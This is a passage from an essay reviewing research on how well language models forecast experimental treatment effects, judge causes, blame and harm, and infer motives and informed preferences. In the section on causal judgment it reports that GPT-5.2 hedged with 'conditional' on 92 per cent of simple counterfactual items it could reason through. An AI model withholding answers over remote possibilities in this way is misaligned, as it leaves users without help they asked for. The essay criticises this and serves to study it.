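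Twenty-one papers is a small sample, and the 862 questions are far from independent because those from one paper share a setting and often a treatment. A few papers with surprising results account for much of the total error. Vivalt acknowledges that studies with detailed registrations may also be the easiest to forecast. Some registrations contained results from pilot studies. For example, the plan for an experiment on nursing home admissions reported racial gaps of 11 to 20 percentage points in the pilot. Without the papers whose plans had pilot findings, Astra's mean squared error rises to 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers. So the models' advantage doesn't depend on these hints, but Vivalt's benchmarks are all statistical, so we don't know how the models compare with human experts on these experiments.

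### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

People mostly want simulated respondents for situations where nobody has run an experiment. They can't check the predicted effects, so they check whether the simulated answers look like real ones, a property called statistical realism. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether this realism goes along with accurate predictions of effects.

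There is no mathematical reason why a model that predicts people's responses accurately should also predict the effect of an intervention accurately, or vice versa. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 out of 100 without a message and 54 with it. A model that predicts 52 and 51 is within 3 points both times, but it predicts that the message lowers support by 1 point when it actually raises it by 4. A model that predicts 70 and 74 is 20 points off both times but gets the effect exactly right.

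Li and Ji used a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant received either no intervention or one of 11, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. To measure action, it gave participants a task that could get up to eight trees planted. Li and Ji converted all three measures to scales from 0 to 100. They gave three language models each participant's profile, including age, education, politics and household appliances, along with the text of any intervention the participant received.

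The models' answers differed from those of the real individuals by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. Two regressions, statistical formulas fitted to the human data, did only slightly better, at 23.0 and 23.7. The gap was larger for treatment effects, which the models missed by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4.

The regressions had an advantage over the language models because they were fitted to real answers from the same experiment. But they used only people's background characteristics, pooled over all the groups, so they couldn't distinguish one intervention from another. Because random assignment makes the groups alike, the regressions should predict almost no effect for any intervention. The language models' errors were therefore apparently about twice as large as those from assuming that no intervention had any effect. Some of the error in both sets of predictions must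 be noise, because Li and Ji calculated effects separately for each country and intervention, and 59,508 people across 62 countries and 12 groups averages only about 80 people per group in each country.

Making the models' answers more realistic often made their predictions of treatment effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added the real answers of six similar people to the prompt, the error for individual answers fell to between 22.8 and 25.0 points, but the error for treatment effects rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about action, the error for effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which led the model through the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before it answered, reduced the error for effects in eight of the nine combinations and lowered the overall error for effects to between 5.4 and 5.8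 points. A researcher who had no experimental results and chose the prompt with the most realistic answers would therefore have chosen the wrong prompt for predicting treatment effects.

The predictions were worst for actions. Belief in climate change barely correlated with getting trees planted among real participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers. Li and Ji think models infer what people will do from what those people believe. A real person who cares about the climate may just want to finish the survey. Stories might well encourage models to expect action anyway, since characters in novels usually act on strong convictions eventually.

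It can't be the whole explanation, though. The prompt about values and obligations raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effects. When Li and Ji told the model not to assume a link between attitudes and action, its predictions about action got worse for all three interventions they tried. They also rewrote the interventions to argue the opposite. The predicted effects on belief fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action moved in no consistent direction. The model seems to have been poor at predicting what would get people to do the task.

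All three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their errors are a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra would perform in the same experiment. But realistic answers from a better model would not show that its predicted effects are accurate either.

### Training on past experiments

Kolluri and colleagues tried to improve the simulations by training models on data from experiments. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 American social science experiments. In one item, a 42-year-old conservative Black woman with an income above $150,000 reads that few 18- to 20-year-olds have any savings, then rates her worry about the economy. The team trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, to predict such answers. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread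 of human answers 26 per cent better than before the training, and 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's.

For each group and question, they measured the match as the average distance the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce the real ones. Only a perfect match in every group would guarantee the right treatment effect, as the example of the model that predicted 52 and 51 shows. The largest gain, 71 per cent, came when the model was trained on some groups in a study and predicted the others. Much of that gain could come from learning how people usually answer the study's questions, which would improve the match without helping the model predict the effect of a new message.

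Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a measure that makes such gains easier to interpret. They ask how much real data a model could replace. Let e_LLM be the model's average error on some task, and let e_N be the error of an ordinary machine-learning program trained on N real cases. The model's equivalent sample size is the smallest N at which the program does at least as well:

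N* = min {N : e_N ≤ e_LLM}

Gao and colleagues described people from a long-running American household survey to open language models and asked the models to predict their hourly wages, whether they owned their homes, and whether they drank or smoked. The equivalent sample size is the number of people whose data a comparison program would need to predict as well as the language model did. It was about 20 for wages and about 600 for home ownership. These figures depend on the comparison program, since a better one would need data on fewer people.

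The measure used for level-1 questions, such as those about wages and home ownership, also extends to treatment effects. Nobody ever observes a single person's effect, so a forecast of it can't be checked directly. Gao and colleagues instead compare the forecast with a transformed outcome. In an experiment that assigns people by a coin toss, they double the outcome for everyone who got the intervention, and double it and make it negative for everyone who didn't. Suppose the intervention is a warmer letter, and a man would give £10 after receiving it and £4 after the other letter. Depending on the coin, he enters the data as 20 or as −8. Neither number is close to the true effect on him, which is £6, but their average equals it. Over many people, the forecaster with the smaller squared error on the transformed outcomes is the one whose forecasts are closer to the true effects.

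A charity could use this method to find out whether a model's advice about its letters is as informative as a trial on 50 households or one on 5,000. It cannot learn this from a correlation or a measure of realism.

### What an average leaves open

Even perfect forecasts of treatment effects would not answer many questions about particular people, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies. Suppose 60 per cent of people agree to a request when asked politely and 40 per cent agree when not. A colleague politely asked Rosa to swap shifts, and she agreed. We can't tell from these percentages whether she agreed because of the politeness or would have agreed anyway.

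The two percentages are compatible with very different populations.

| Kind of person | Population A (%) | Population B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees either way | 40 | 0 |
| Agrees only if the request is polite | 20 | 60 |
| Agrees only if it isn't | 0 | 40 |
| Refuses either way | 40 | 0 |

In both populations, 60 per cent of people agree to a polite request and 40 per cent to a blunt one. Of those who agree to a polite request, a third do so because it is polite in population A (20 out of 60), and all do in population B. If p₁ is the rate of agreement to polite requests and p₀ is the rate for blunt ones, this share is at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ when politeness raises the rate, and at most the smaller of (1 − p₀)/p₁ and 1. Here, the share can be anywhere from one third to one.

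As with Anna's apology, the range shrinks to its lower end, here one third, if we assume politeness never puts anyone off. The assumption is sensible for shift swaps, though some people find elaborate courtesy suspicious. A model could have learned such assumptions from narrative text, but they would not raise its score on Vivalt's test, because a forecaster who assumed population B would score just as well.

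Knowing how different groups respond also helps. Suppose half the staff are older, and 80 per cent of them agree to a polite request but only 20 per cent to a blunt one. Among younger staff the figures are 40 and 60 per cent. The overall rates are still 60 and 40 per cent, but at least 60 per cent of the older staff must agree only if the request is polite, and they make up at least 30 per cent of the whole workforce. Among everyone who agreed to a polite request, the share who did so because it was polite is therefore at least a half, instead of at least a third. If Rosa is one of the older staff, the probability that she agreed because of the politeness is at least three quarters.

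Statisticians call such a difference between groups an interaction, and models have been worse at predicting interactions than overall effects. In a replication of 154 psychology experiments described in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Experiments measure interactions less precisely, so some of the original interactions may not have been real. Even so, a model that can predict the average response but is poor at predicting who responds will have trouble with questions about Rosa.

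More detail about the individual might improve these predictions, and several research groups have built "digital twins", simulations of specific people based on what those people have told researchers. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that such twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent. Researchers can check a twin's views by asking the person it represents. They can also address the level-3 question by giving the same simulated "Rosa" both a polite and a blunt request and comparing the answers, but no experiment could confirm the result, because the real Rosa heard only one of the requests.

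### Stories or research papers

The experiments in these tests concern ordinary human behaviour, so models that forecast their results well must have learned something about that behaviour from text. They might have learned it from novels and news, or from the social science literature, which contains thousands of summaries of what happened when researchers changed one thing. Testing a model on unpublished results rules out memory of those results but not of similar ones. A model that has read about dozens of experiments with reminder letters can forecast the result of another without understanding why people forget things.

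Models can predict research findings without help from stories. The Decoder's *LLMs can outperform neuroscientists at predicting research outcomes* describes a test on results in neuroscience, a subject about which novels contain little information. Extra training on neuroscience papers raised a small model's accuracy by 3 percentage points. Models could also be predicting social science findings without relying on stories.

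Vivalt found that prompting the models to consider the relevant literature did not systematically improve their forecasts, perhaps because knowledge of the literature isn't what limits them or because they were already using it. Forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions, possibly because the models understood the situation better. But research plans often state how large an effect the study could detect, and a model that knows the conventions of economics can use that as a clue to what the researchers expect.

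The best evidence for learning from general writing comes from GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019. Wilkens cites a study by Kozlowski and colleagues in which GPT-3 reproduced the differences between Republicans and Democrats over COVID-19 policy in 84 per cent of cases. The training text contained no research on the pandemic, but it did contain a great deal of political news and argument, which was apparently enough for GPT-3 to predict which party would object to which measures. Differences between parties are level-1 facts, however, and GPT-3 did not have to predict the effects of any message or policy.

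Li and Ji's results are slight evidence against the idea that models learn to make these predictions mainly from fiction. Their models gave better estimates for interventions based on social norms than for those that ask people to imagine something personal, such as their future selves. One might expect models that had learned mainly from fiction to be good at imagined experience. Li and Ji suggest that the difference arises because writers state norms explicitly, while participants draw on personal experience that they never write down.

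A model trained only on old text could help separate the two explanations. Talkie's training text stops at 1930, so it includes plenty of novels, sermons and newspapers but almost no experimental social science. Researchers could rewrite a few dozen survey experiments in the language of the 1920s, leaving out those on modern subjects, and test whether Talkie's forecasts correlate with the results. A clear correlation would be strong evidence that models can learn to predict people's responses from ordinary writing. A failure would be less informative, because Talkie might fail simply because it is a weak model. GPT-3.5 also failed, even though it had modern social science in its training text.

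## Judging cause, blame and harm by what would have happened otherwise

Anna and Ben's friendship would probably have survived if Anna had apologised. It might also have survived if Ben had let the matter drop or chosen another date for the wedding. Most people would name only one or two of these as causes of the break, and their choice would depend on what they think friends owe each other.

Psychologists use the term "causal selection" for picking out one of several contributing factors as "the" cause. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a merry-go-round horse that can carry only one child. Suzy is riding it when Billy, who doesn't have permission, climbs on too, and the horse breaks under their combined weight. It would have held if either child had stayed off. But when asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes, because he broke a rule and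 Suzy didn't.

If the rule had banned Suzy instead, the horse would still have held one child but not two, so what would have happened without Billy would be the same. Yet people would probably call Suzy the cause. They seem to reason much like the students who mentally undid whatever was unusual about Mr Jones's drive home, except that here the unusual thing is a broken rule.

### When the but-for test fails

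The simplest formal test of causation asks whether the outcome would have happened but for the event. This is a level-3 question, and when the background is uncertain the answer is a probability. Pearl's name for it is the probability of necessity:

PN = P(Y_x′ = y′ | x, y)

The probability of necessity is the chance that the outcome would have been different without the event, given that both occurred. For Rosa, who agreed to swap shifts when her colleague asked politely, it is the chance that she would have refused if her colleague had not asked politely.

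The but-for test doesn't distinguish between Suzy and Billy, since both pass. Some obvious causes also fail it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2018) describes a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, each passes the test. But if either would have been enough, neither passes, because the other would have burned the forest down anyway.

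A related problem arises when one cause acts before another can. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a story in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles this by holding some facts fixed while the suspected cause changes. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack counts as a cause.

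Judging causes draws on counterfactual judgment but also requires a decision about which alternatives are relevant. A language model could therefore correctly say that Batman would have died anyway and still get the cause of his death wrong, or identify the cause correctly and be wrong about whether he would have died anyway.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of how responsible each cause is. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause alone. Then

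degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of Mr B's supporters had voted for Mr G, the score would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So k is 5, and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the actual vote had been 6–5, k would be zero and each of the six majority voters would have a degree of responsibility of 1. In the fire where either source was enough, the match and the lightning each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

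These figures don't add up to 1 because they measure how close each person came to being decisive. In a 6–5 vote, all six voters in the majority were decisive.

Blame also depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define it as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given the information they had. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One has live bullets and the others have blanks, but none of them knows who has the live ones. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern adds that in legal arguments, what someone should have known may matter more than what they actually knew. A doctor whose drug kills a patient is fully responsible for the death, but perhaps not to blame if no doctor could have been expected to know about the side effect.

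The simple measure doesn't separate Billy from Suzy, since it gives both a degree of responsibility of 1. To capture people's preference for Billy, Halpern adds a ranking of how normal the alternatives are. Billy obeying the rule would be more normal than what happened, but Suzy giving up her place to a boy who shouldn't be there would not. The ranking has to come from outside the causal model, and it brings values into the calculation.

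### Harm depends on a baseline

The usual philosophical definition of harm also compares what happened with what would have happened. An action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. Let a be the action, y the outcome, U the value of an outcome to the person affected, and d a default action to compare with. The harm is then

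h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_d = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. The maximum ensures that only better alternatives count.

They show why this matters by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover on their own. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The results below assume that each drug's effect is unrelated to whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

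| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive (%) | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (%) | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated (%) | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments raise survival by 30 points, so they would look equally good in a trial that only counted survivors. But treatment 2 kills a tenth of all patients given it, who would have lived without it, and treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. To build this preference into a decision, the researchers subtract the expected harm, multiplied by a chosen weight, from the expected value of each option. The expected harm can't be calculated from average effects alone.

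The standard difficulty is telling harm apart from a failure to help. Suppose Alice considers giving Bob her golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bob is worse off than if she had given them to him, so the definition seems to imply that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues reply that the right default here is that Alice keeps her own clubs, so the harm is zero. If Alice were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs, and keeping them would harm him.

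Beckers and colleagues prefer a default level of well-being to a default action. In their example, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They object to a default action with the case of a doctor who follows the official guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor did no harm, which is hard to believe. Richens and colleagues would answer that the default here should be no treatment.

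Both replies depend on choosing a baseline, and neither paper offers a general rule for doing so. The choice reflects what people are entitled to expect. Narrative text might teach a language model a good deal about these expectations, because complaints, advice columns and novels are full of people who think somebody let them down. A model could learn that an American waiter expects a tip, even if it were bad at working out what would have happened in an unusual case.

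### MoCa and the weighing of factors

Nie and colleagues were among the first to test in detail whether language models judge causes and wrongs as people do. They took 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, in which psychologists had changed a few words at a time to see what affected people's judgments. In 144 of the stories, the question was whether someone or something caused an outcome, and in the other 62 it was whether an action was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no for each story. The researchers labelled a story "yes" if more than 60 per cent of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40 per cent did, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

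GPT-4 agreed with people on 43.1 per cent of the causal stories and 41.9 per cent of the moral ones, the best result of any model on both. Always answering "ambiguous" would have matched people on more of the moral stories, 46.8 per cent. The models did better when only clear cases counted. Given one moral story that most people answered with yes and another that most answered with no, GPT-4 leaned more towards yes on the first about 74 per cent of the time. For causal stories the figure was 61 per cent. Chance would give 50 per cent in both cases.

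The researchers also labelled each story with the factors it varied. For causal stories, these were whether all the events were needed or any one was enough, whether the event was abnormal, what kind of norm it broke, whether the person knew what they were doing, whether they acted or failed to act, and whether the event came early or late. The researchers measured a factor's weight as the average rate of yes answers in stories with a feature minus the rate in stories without it. For example, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal. The table gives some of the comparisons.

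| Factor | People's tendency | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal event | More likely to call it the cause | One version of GPT-3.5 went further than people, and the smallest models showed no such tendency |
| Kind of norm | Breaking a rule counts for more than being unusual | GPT-4 was similar, but ChatGPT did the reverse |
| Avoidability | Harm that would have happened anyway is more acceptable | GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude were much more lenient about it than the other models |
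| Who benefits | More lenient when people also save themselves | GPT-4 and ChatGPT were more lenient when only others benefited |
| Means or side effect | More lenient when the harm is a side effect | No model showed a clear preference |

Avoidability requires counterfactual judgment more directly than the other factors do, and the stronger models' answers evidently reflected it. Their disagreements with people mostly had other causes. The researchers read GPT-4's explanations of 20 answers that differed from people's and found no mistakes about the facts of the stories, only differences in how it weighed them.

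Since the stories came from many different papers, a factor's measured weight may partly reflect other differences between the stories. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, avoided this by generating stories from causal diagrams, which show which events lead to which. They had GPT-4 fill in the details and combined the pieces into eight versions of each of 50 scenarios. In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will temporarily close a popular space. The closure is either necessary for the improvement or a by-product of it, and it either depends on Noor or would happen anyway because of a city order. Noor acts in some versions and fails to stop a colleague in others.

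GPT-4, Claude 2 and a hundred people judged versions of ten scenarios. Both models and the people were more lenient when the harm was a side effect or would have happened anyway. For people, whether the harm was avoidable had more than twice the effect of whether it was a means or a side effect. Whether the character acted or merely stood by had no clear effect, although many earlier studies found that people judge actions more harshly than inaction. The models' agreement with people is less impressive because the text stated outright when the harm would still happen, so the models had to use a counterfactual but not work one out.

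### Causal judgment in later models

Other researchers have turned the same kind of causal story into standard tests with yes-or-no answers. One of the best known is the causal judgment part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. People averaged 69.6 per cent on it. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, explain that this score is so low because the correct answer is whatever the majority said. If people split 51 to 49 on a story, about half of them are wrong by definition. A model could score higher than almost anybody by predicting the majority answer well.

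Zhang and colleagues expanded the test to 1,093 stories. In one, Janet's job is to oil the machines in a factory, but she forgets one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices and doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. The question is whether Kate's failure to oil it caused the breakdown. The expected answer is yes, because she knowingly left the machine unoiled, even though oiling it wasn't her responsibility.

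Seven ordinary models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored between 59 and 65 per cent. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 65.75 per cent. Two reasoning models did worse, with DeepSeek R1 at 57 per cent and QwQ at 55, barely above the 53.8 per cent that always answering "yes" would score. The researchers then had the models list the events, judge whether each was necessary, sufficient, deliberate or against a norm, and apply fixed rules to reach a verdict. This raised GPT-4 to 72 per cent and R1 to 70. But the researchers had also used those rules to check the answer key, and the rules agreed with the key on every story that GPT-4o had rewritten, which was most of the test. Some of the gain must therefore come from giving the models rules that matched the key so closely.

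*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 45 per cent of such causal questions correctly. The model tended to see causes where people didn't, and sometimes missed the role of norms. One might expect these errors from a model that applied only the but-for test, because that test counts both Suzy and Billy as causes.

A newer model, GPT-5.2, has shown the opposite fault. In an example from *CausalT5k* (2026), Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. Asked whether the machine would have beeped if he hadn't pressed the button, a model is expected to say no. The older GPT-4 Turbo did, but GPT-5.2 said that it depends, since the machine might have a timer or a second trigger. GPT-5.2 chose "conditional" 92 per cent of the time, although it could evidently do the reasoning. Its caution has some basis, since the story doesn't rule out a timer, but withholding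 judgment because of a remote possibility is of little help to anyone trying to find out what went wrong.

### Similar verdicts, different motives

Two people can agree that someone behaved well but disagree about that person's motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, tested language models for this kind of disagreement with a story in which a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher had five models answer as 200 simulated people for each version of the story, with ages and backgrounds matched to the human groups.

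The models ranked the physician's character much as people did. Correlations with the smaller group were between 0.90 and 0.95, but this is weak evidence because each correlation compares only four averages. The models differed more from people on the motives. The table shows how much the average ratings rose or fell when the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rater | Good character | Sense of duty | Wish to help others | Hostility to a colleague |
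|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People thought the whistleblower was dutiful and perhaps a little hostile, but no keener to help others than a physician who kept quiet. All five models rated the whistleblower much keener to help than the quiet physician. The link between ratings of the physician's hostility and character was also weaker in the models than in people, significantly so in four of the five.

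Motives matter for counterfactual judgment because they determine what someone would have done in other circumstances. A physician who acted from duty would also have reported a friend, but one who acted from spite might not have. A model that attributes only good intentions would therefore probably be wrong about what the spiteful physician would have done, even though its judgment of the actual report matched most people's. Wu and Dreher didn't test this, so it remains an inference. They also don't know why the models attribute such good motives. Post-training could be responsible, as could fiction, in which whistleblowers are usually heroes.

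The people may not be right about the physician either, since the story is invented and there is no true motive to discover. The ratings show that the models would be poor substitutes for people in a study of whistleblowing, but not that the models misread anyone.

### What affects models' judgments of blame

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, studied the factors behind verdicts of blame in models' answers and internal workings. They wrote 7,639 questions in English and Chinese, some from classic psychological scenarios and others from conflicts described on Reddit. In one scenario, a general orders artillery practice on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader knows about the workers but picks that building, and the soldier who fires knows too. The model has to rate the responsibility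 of each of the three as high, medium, low or none, and rate how much blame each deserves.

Two psychologists answered the questions, and the researchers kept only the 86.8 per cent on which the two agreed. Of 32 models, xAI's Grok 4.3 did best, matching the psychologists on 58.0 per cent of questions. Its ranking of the people within a scenario correlated with theirs at 0.627. It was often wrong about the level of blame, though some of its errors must have been as small as answering "medium" instead of "high". Most models were more accurate about responsibility than about blame, but they were better at ranking people by blame.

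The researchers then examined five small open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to read five features of a person's situation from the network's internal activity:

- whether the person acted deliberately
- whether they acted freely
- whether they foresaw the outcome, or should have
- whether they could have prevented it
- whether they had a duty to prevent it

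Probes recovered intention and duty most accurately, reaching nearly 90 per cent in the three larger models, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were less accurate for foreknowledge.

A probe can read a feature that the model doesn't use, so Yu and colleagues pushed the network's activity in the direction that a probe associated with a feature such as a stronger duty, and recorded whether the verdict became harsher. They also pushed it the other way and compared the results with those of random pushes of the same size. In the middle and later parts of the network, strengthening intention or duty raised the responsibility and blame assigned in all five models, and weakening them had the opposite effect. Changing the ability to prevent the outcome had the fewest reliable effects.

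That last feature is the closest of the five to the but-for test, since it concerns whether the person could have changed the outcome. These small models seem to assign blame mainly by what people intended and who was supposed to prevent the harm. This would be a sensible shortcut for a model that learned from stories, where writers usually make duties and intentions plain. But the push may have failed only because the probe had found the wrong direction. The leading models of late 2026 could also work quite differently.

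A model's verdict should also stay the same when a story is reworded. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by making small changes to stories in which a narrator describes a conflict. Models changed their verdict in 8.9 per cent of cases where they had first blamed the other person, 29.8 per cent where they had blamed the narrator, and about half where they had blamed everyone or no one. Some of the changes added new material, such as self-criticism by the narrator, so not every reversal was a mistake. Still, the verdicts were least stable when fault was shared, as it is in most quarrels between friends.

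### Whether models should match people

Nie and colleagues avoided the word "accuracy" because they didn't want to imply that agreeing with people is always better. People's judgments about causes depend on rules, on whether someone acted or stood by, and on the order of events. Fränken and colleagues add that moral judgments also depend on how severe the outcome is. People will judge a driver who runs a red light more harshly if a child is crossing, even though the driver has done the same thing either way.

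On some causal tasks, models reason better than people by the usual standards. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) used problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect, such as rain and a sprinkler wetting a lawn. When the lawn is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on. People make this adjustment only weakly, while most models make it strongly. Most models also avoid people's tendency to treat the two causes as connected when they aren't. Models don't have this advantage on every kind of problem, however. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people averaged 71 per cent on questions about everyday causes, and 46 models made similar errors. Minor changes of wording often led both to make mistakes.

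In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 recent models about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has damaged their health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. Seven of the models answered both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 versions in all. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the drinking, smoking or drug use at 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated it at 4.42.

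People and models differed over whether the patient's past behaviour should affect who gets the kidney. In an earlier study, 67.6 per cent of people gave it to the other patient. Models did so in 9.4 per cent of cases with reasoning and 24.7 per cent without, and mostly chose at random. They also rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9. In their written reasoning, they usually described the patient as responsible but put equal treatment first. Doctors and philosophers disagree about whether that is correct, so it would be odd to count it as an error. Whether a model's verdicts also guide its own actions is a separate question.

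The same study varied what the patient knew. When the patient had no way of finding out that the habit was dangerous, people's ratings hardly changed, but the models' ratings of responsibility and fault fell sharply. The models' ratings fell about as far when somebody had wrongly assured the patient that the habit was safe. Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame supports the models here, because a patient who couldn't have known of the risk had no reason to expect to be responsible for the illness. Training a model to match people more closely on this point would probably make it worse at assigning blame.

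But people's attention to norms can be useful when they judge causes. To stop the next horse from breaking, it is better to tell Billy to keep off than to tell Suzy, and calling Billy the cause points to that remedy. Norms are also part of negligence law, under which a court considers whether someone breached a duty before considering what the breach caused. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system for auditing accidents involving several AI agents. The system takes duties into account but is meant to exclude the effect of how conspicuous each contributor was. It uses a legal standard for causation called the NESS test, under which an event is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Under this test, the arsonist's match is a cause of the fire even if lightning also struck.

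The right standard therefore depends on what someone wants to know. If Anna asks whether Ben's family will blame her, a good answer predicts their verdict, biases included. If she asks whether an apology would have saved the friendship, who was in the wrong matters only so far as Ben's own sense of grievance would have affected his response. When people are divided, as they were on 75 of MoCa's 206 stories, a model that reported the division would be more useful than one that guessed the majority view.

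Most tests of blame and causal selection collect a single verdict, so they can't distinguish a model that misjudges what would have happened from one that weighs norms differently. A better test would include two questions about the merry-go-round: whether the horse would have held without Billy, and whether Billy caused it to break. It would then repeat both questions with the rule changed to ban Suzy instead of Billy. A model with sound counterfactual judgment should give the same answer to the first question both times. If it has also learned how people assign causes, it should predict that their answer to the second will change.

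## Whether these judgments shape a model's values and conduct

Ben still doesn't know that Anna missed his wedding because her father had a heart attack that morning. She has written him a letter to explain, but he has told a friend that he will throw away anything she sends. If he knew why she stayed away, he would probably want to read the letter. Most people would say that reading it would be better for him, because his wish to throw it away depends on a mistake. A judgment about what is good for Ben can therefore rest on a counterfactual about what he would want if he knew more.

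### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers define a person's good as what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want for them as they actually are. Peter Railton developed this ideal-adviser account in the 1980s. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. What advisers would want for the actual person may differ from what they would want for themselves. A fully informed Ben would have no use for Anna's letter, since he would already know what it said, but he would want the actual Ben to read it.

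In the 1990s Connie Rosati questioned whether each person has a single fully informed version. You may have to live a certain kind of life to know what it is like, and living it changes you. Someone who spent 20 years as a monk and then 20 as a trader might advise their younger self differently from someone who did the reverse. Both would have had all the relevant experience, and the account gives no basis for choosing between their advice. Fogel's railways raised a similar problem, because the consequences depended on how the premise came about. The problem is less serious for Ben, who lacks only one fact.

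Consent can be hypothetical too. A surgeon has to ask a patient who is awake, but usually assumes that an unconscious accident victim would have agreed to the operation. If the surgeon considers only what most patients want, this answer is associational, and it will be wrong for a patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions. Even a correct answer may not justify much. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement, so it can't bind anyone as a real one does.

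Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea of informed preference to AI in 2004. He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. In a simple case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An AI that gave him box B would go against his request but give him what he would have chosen had he known. The extrapolation is far longer for humanity as a whole, and Yudkowsky wanted the AI to hold back where people's extrapolated wishes conflicted or were too hard to predict.

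People sometimes apply the same test to a model's own values. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered whether he would prefer the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus or that of a median human. He thought it would be "a pretty close call" and that he would probably pick Claude. This is one researcher's impression, since nobody can run either extrapolation.

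To predict what Ben would want, a model would have to infer from his anger what he cares about, identify which of his wishes depend on the false belief, and change only those. If he also resents Anna for never repaying a loan, learning about the heart attack shouldn't change that. The model must also avoid attributing its own values to Ben. Several models attributed kinder motives to a whistleblowing physician than people did, and a model that does this might predict that an informed Ben would be more forgiving than he really would be.

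### Knowing and caring

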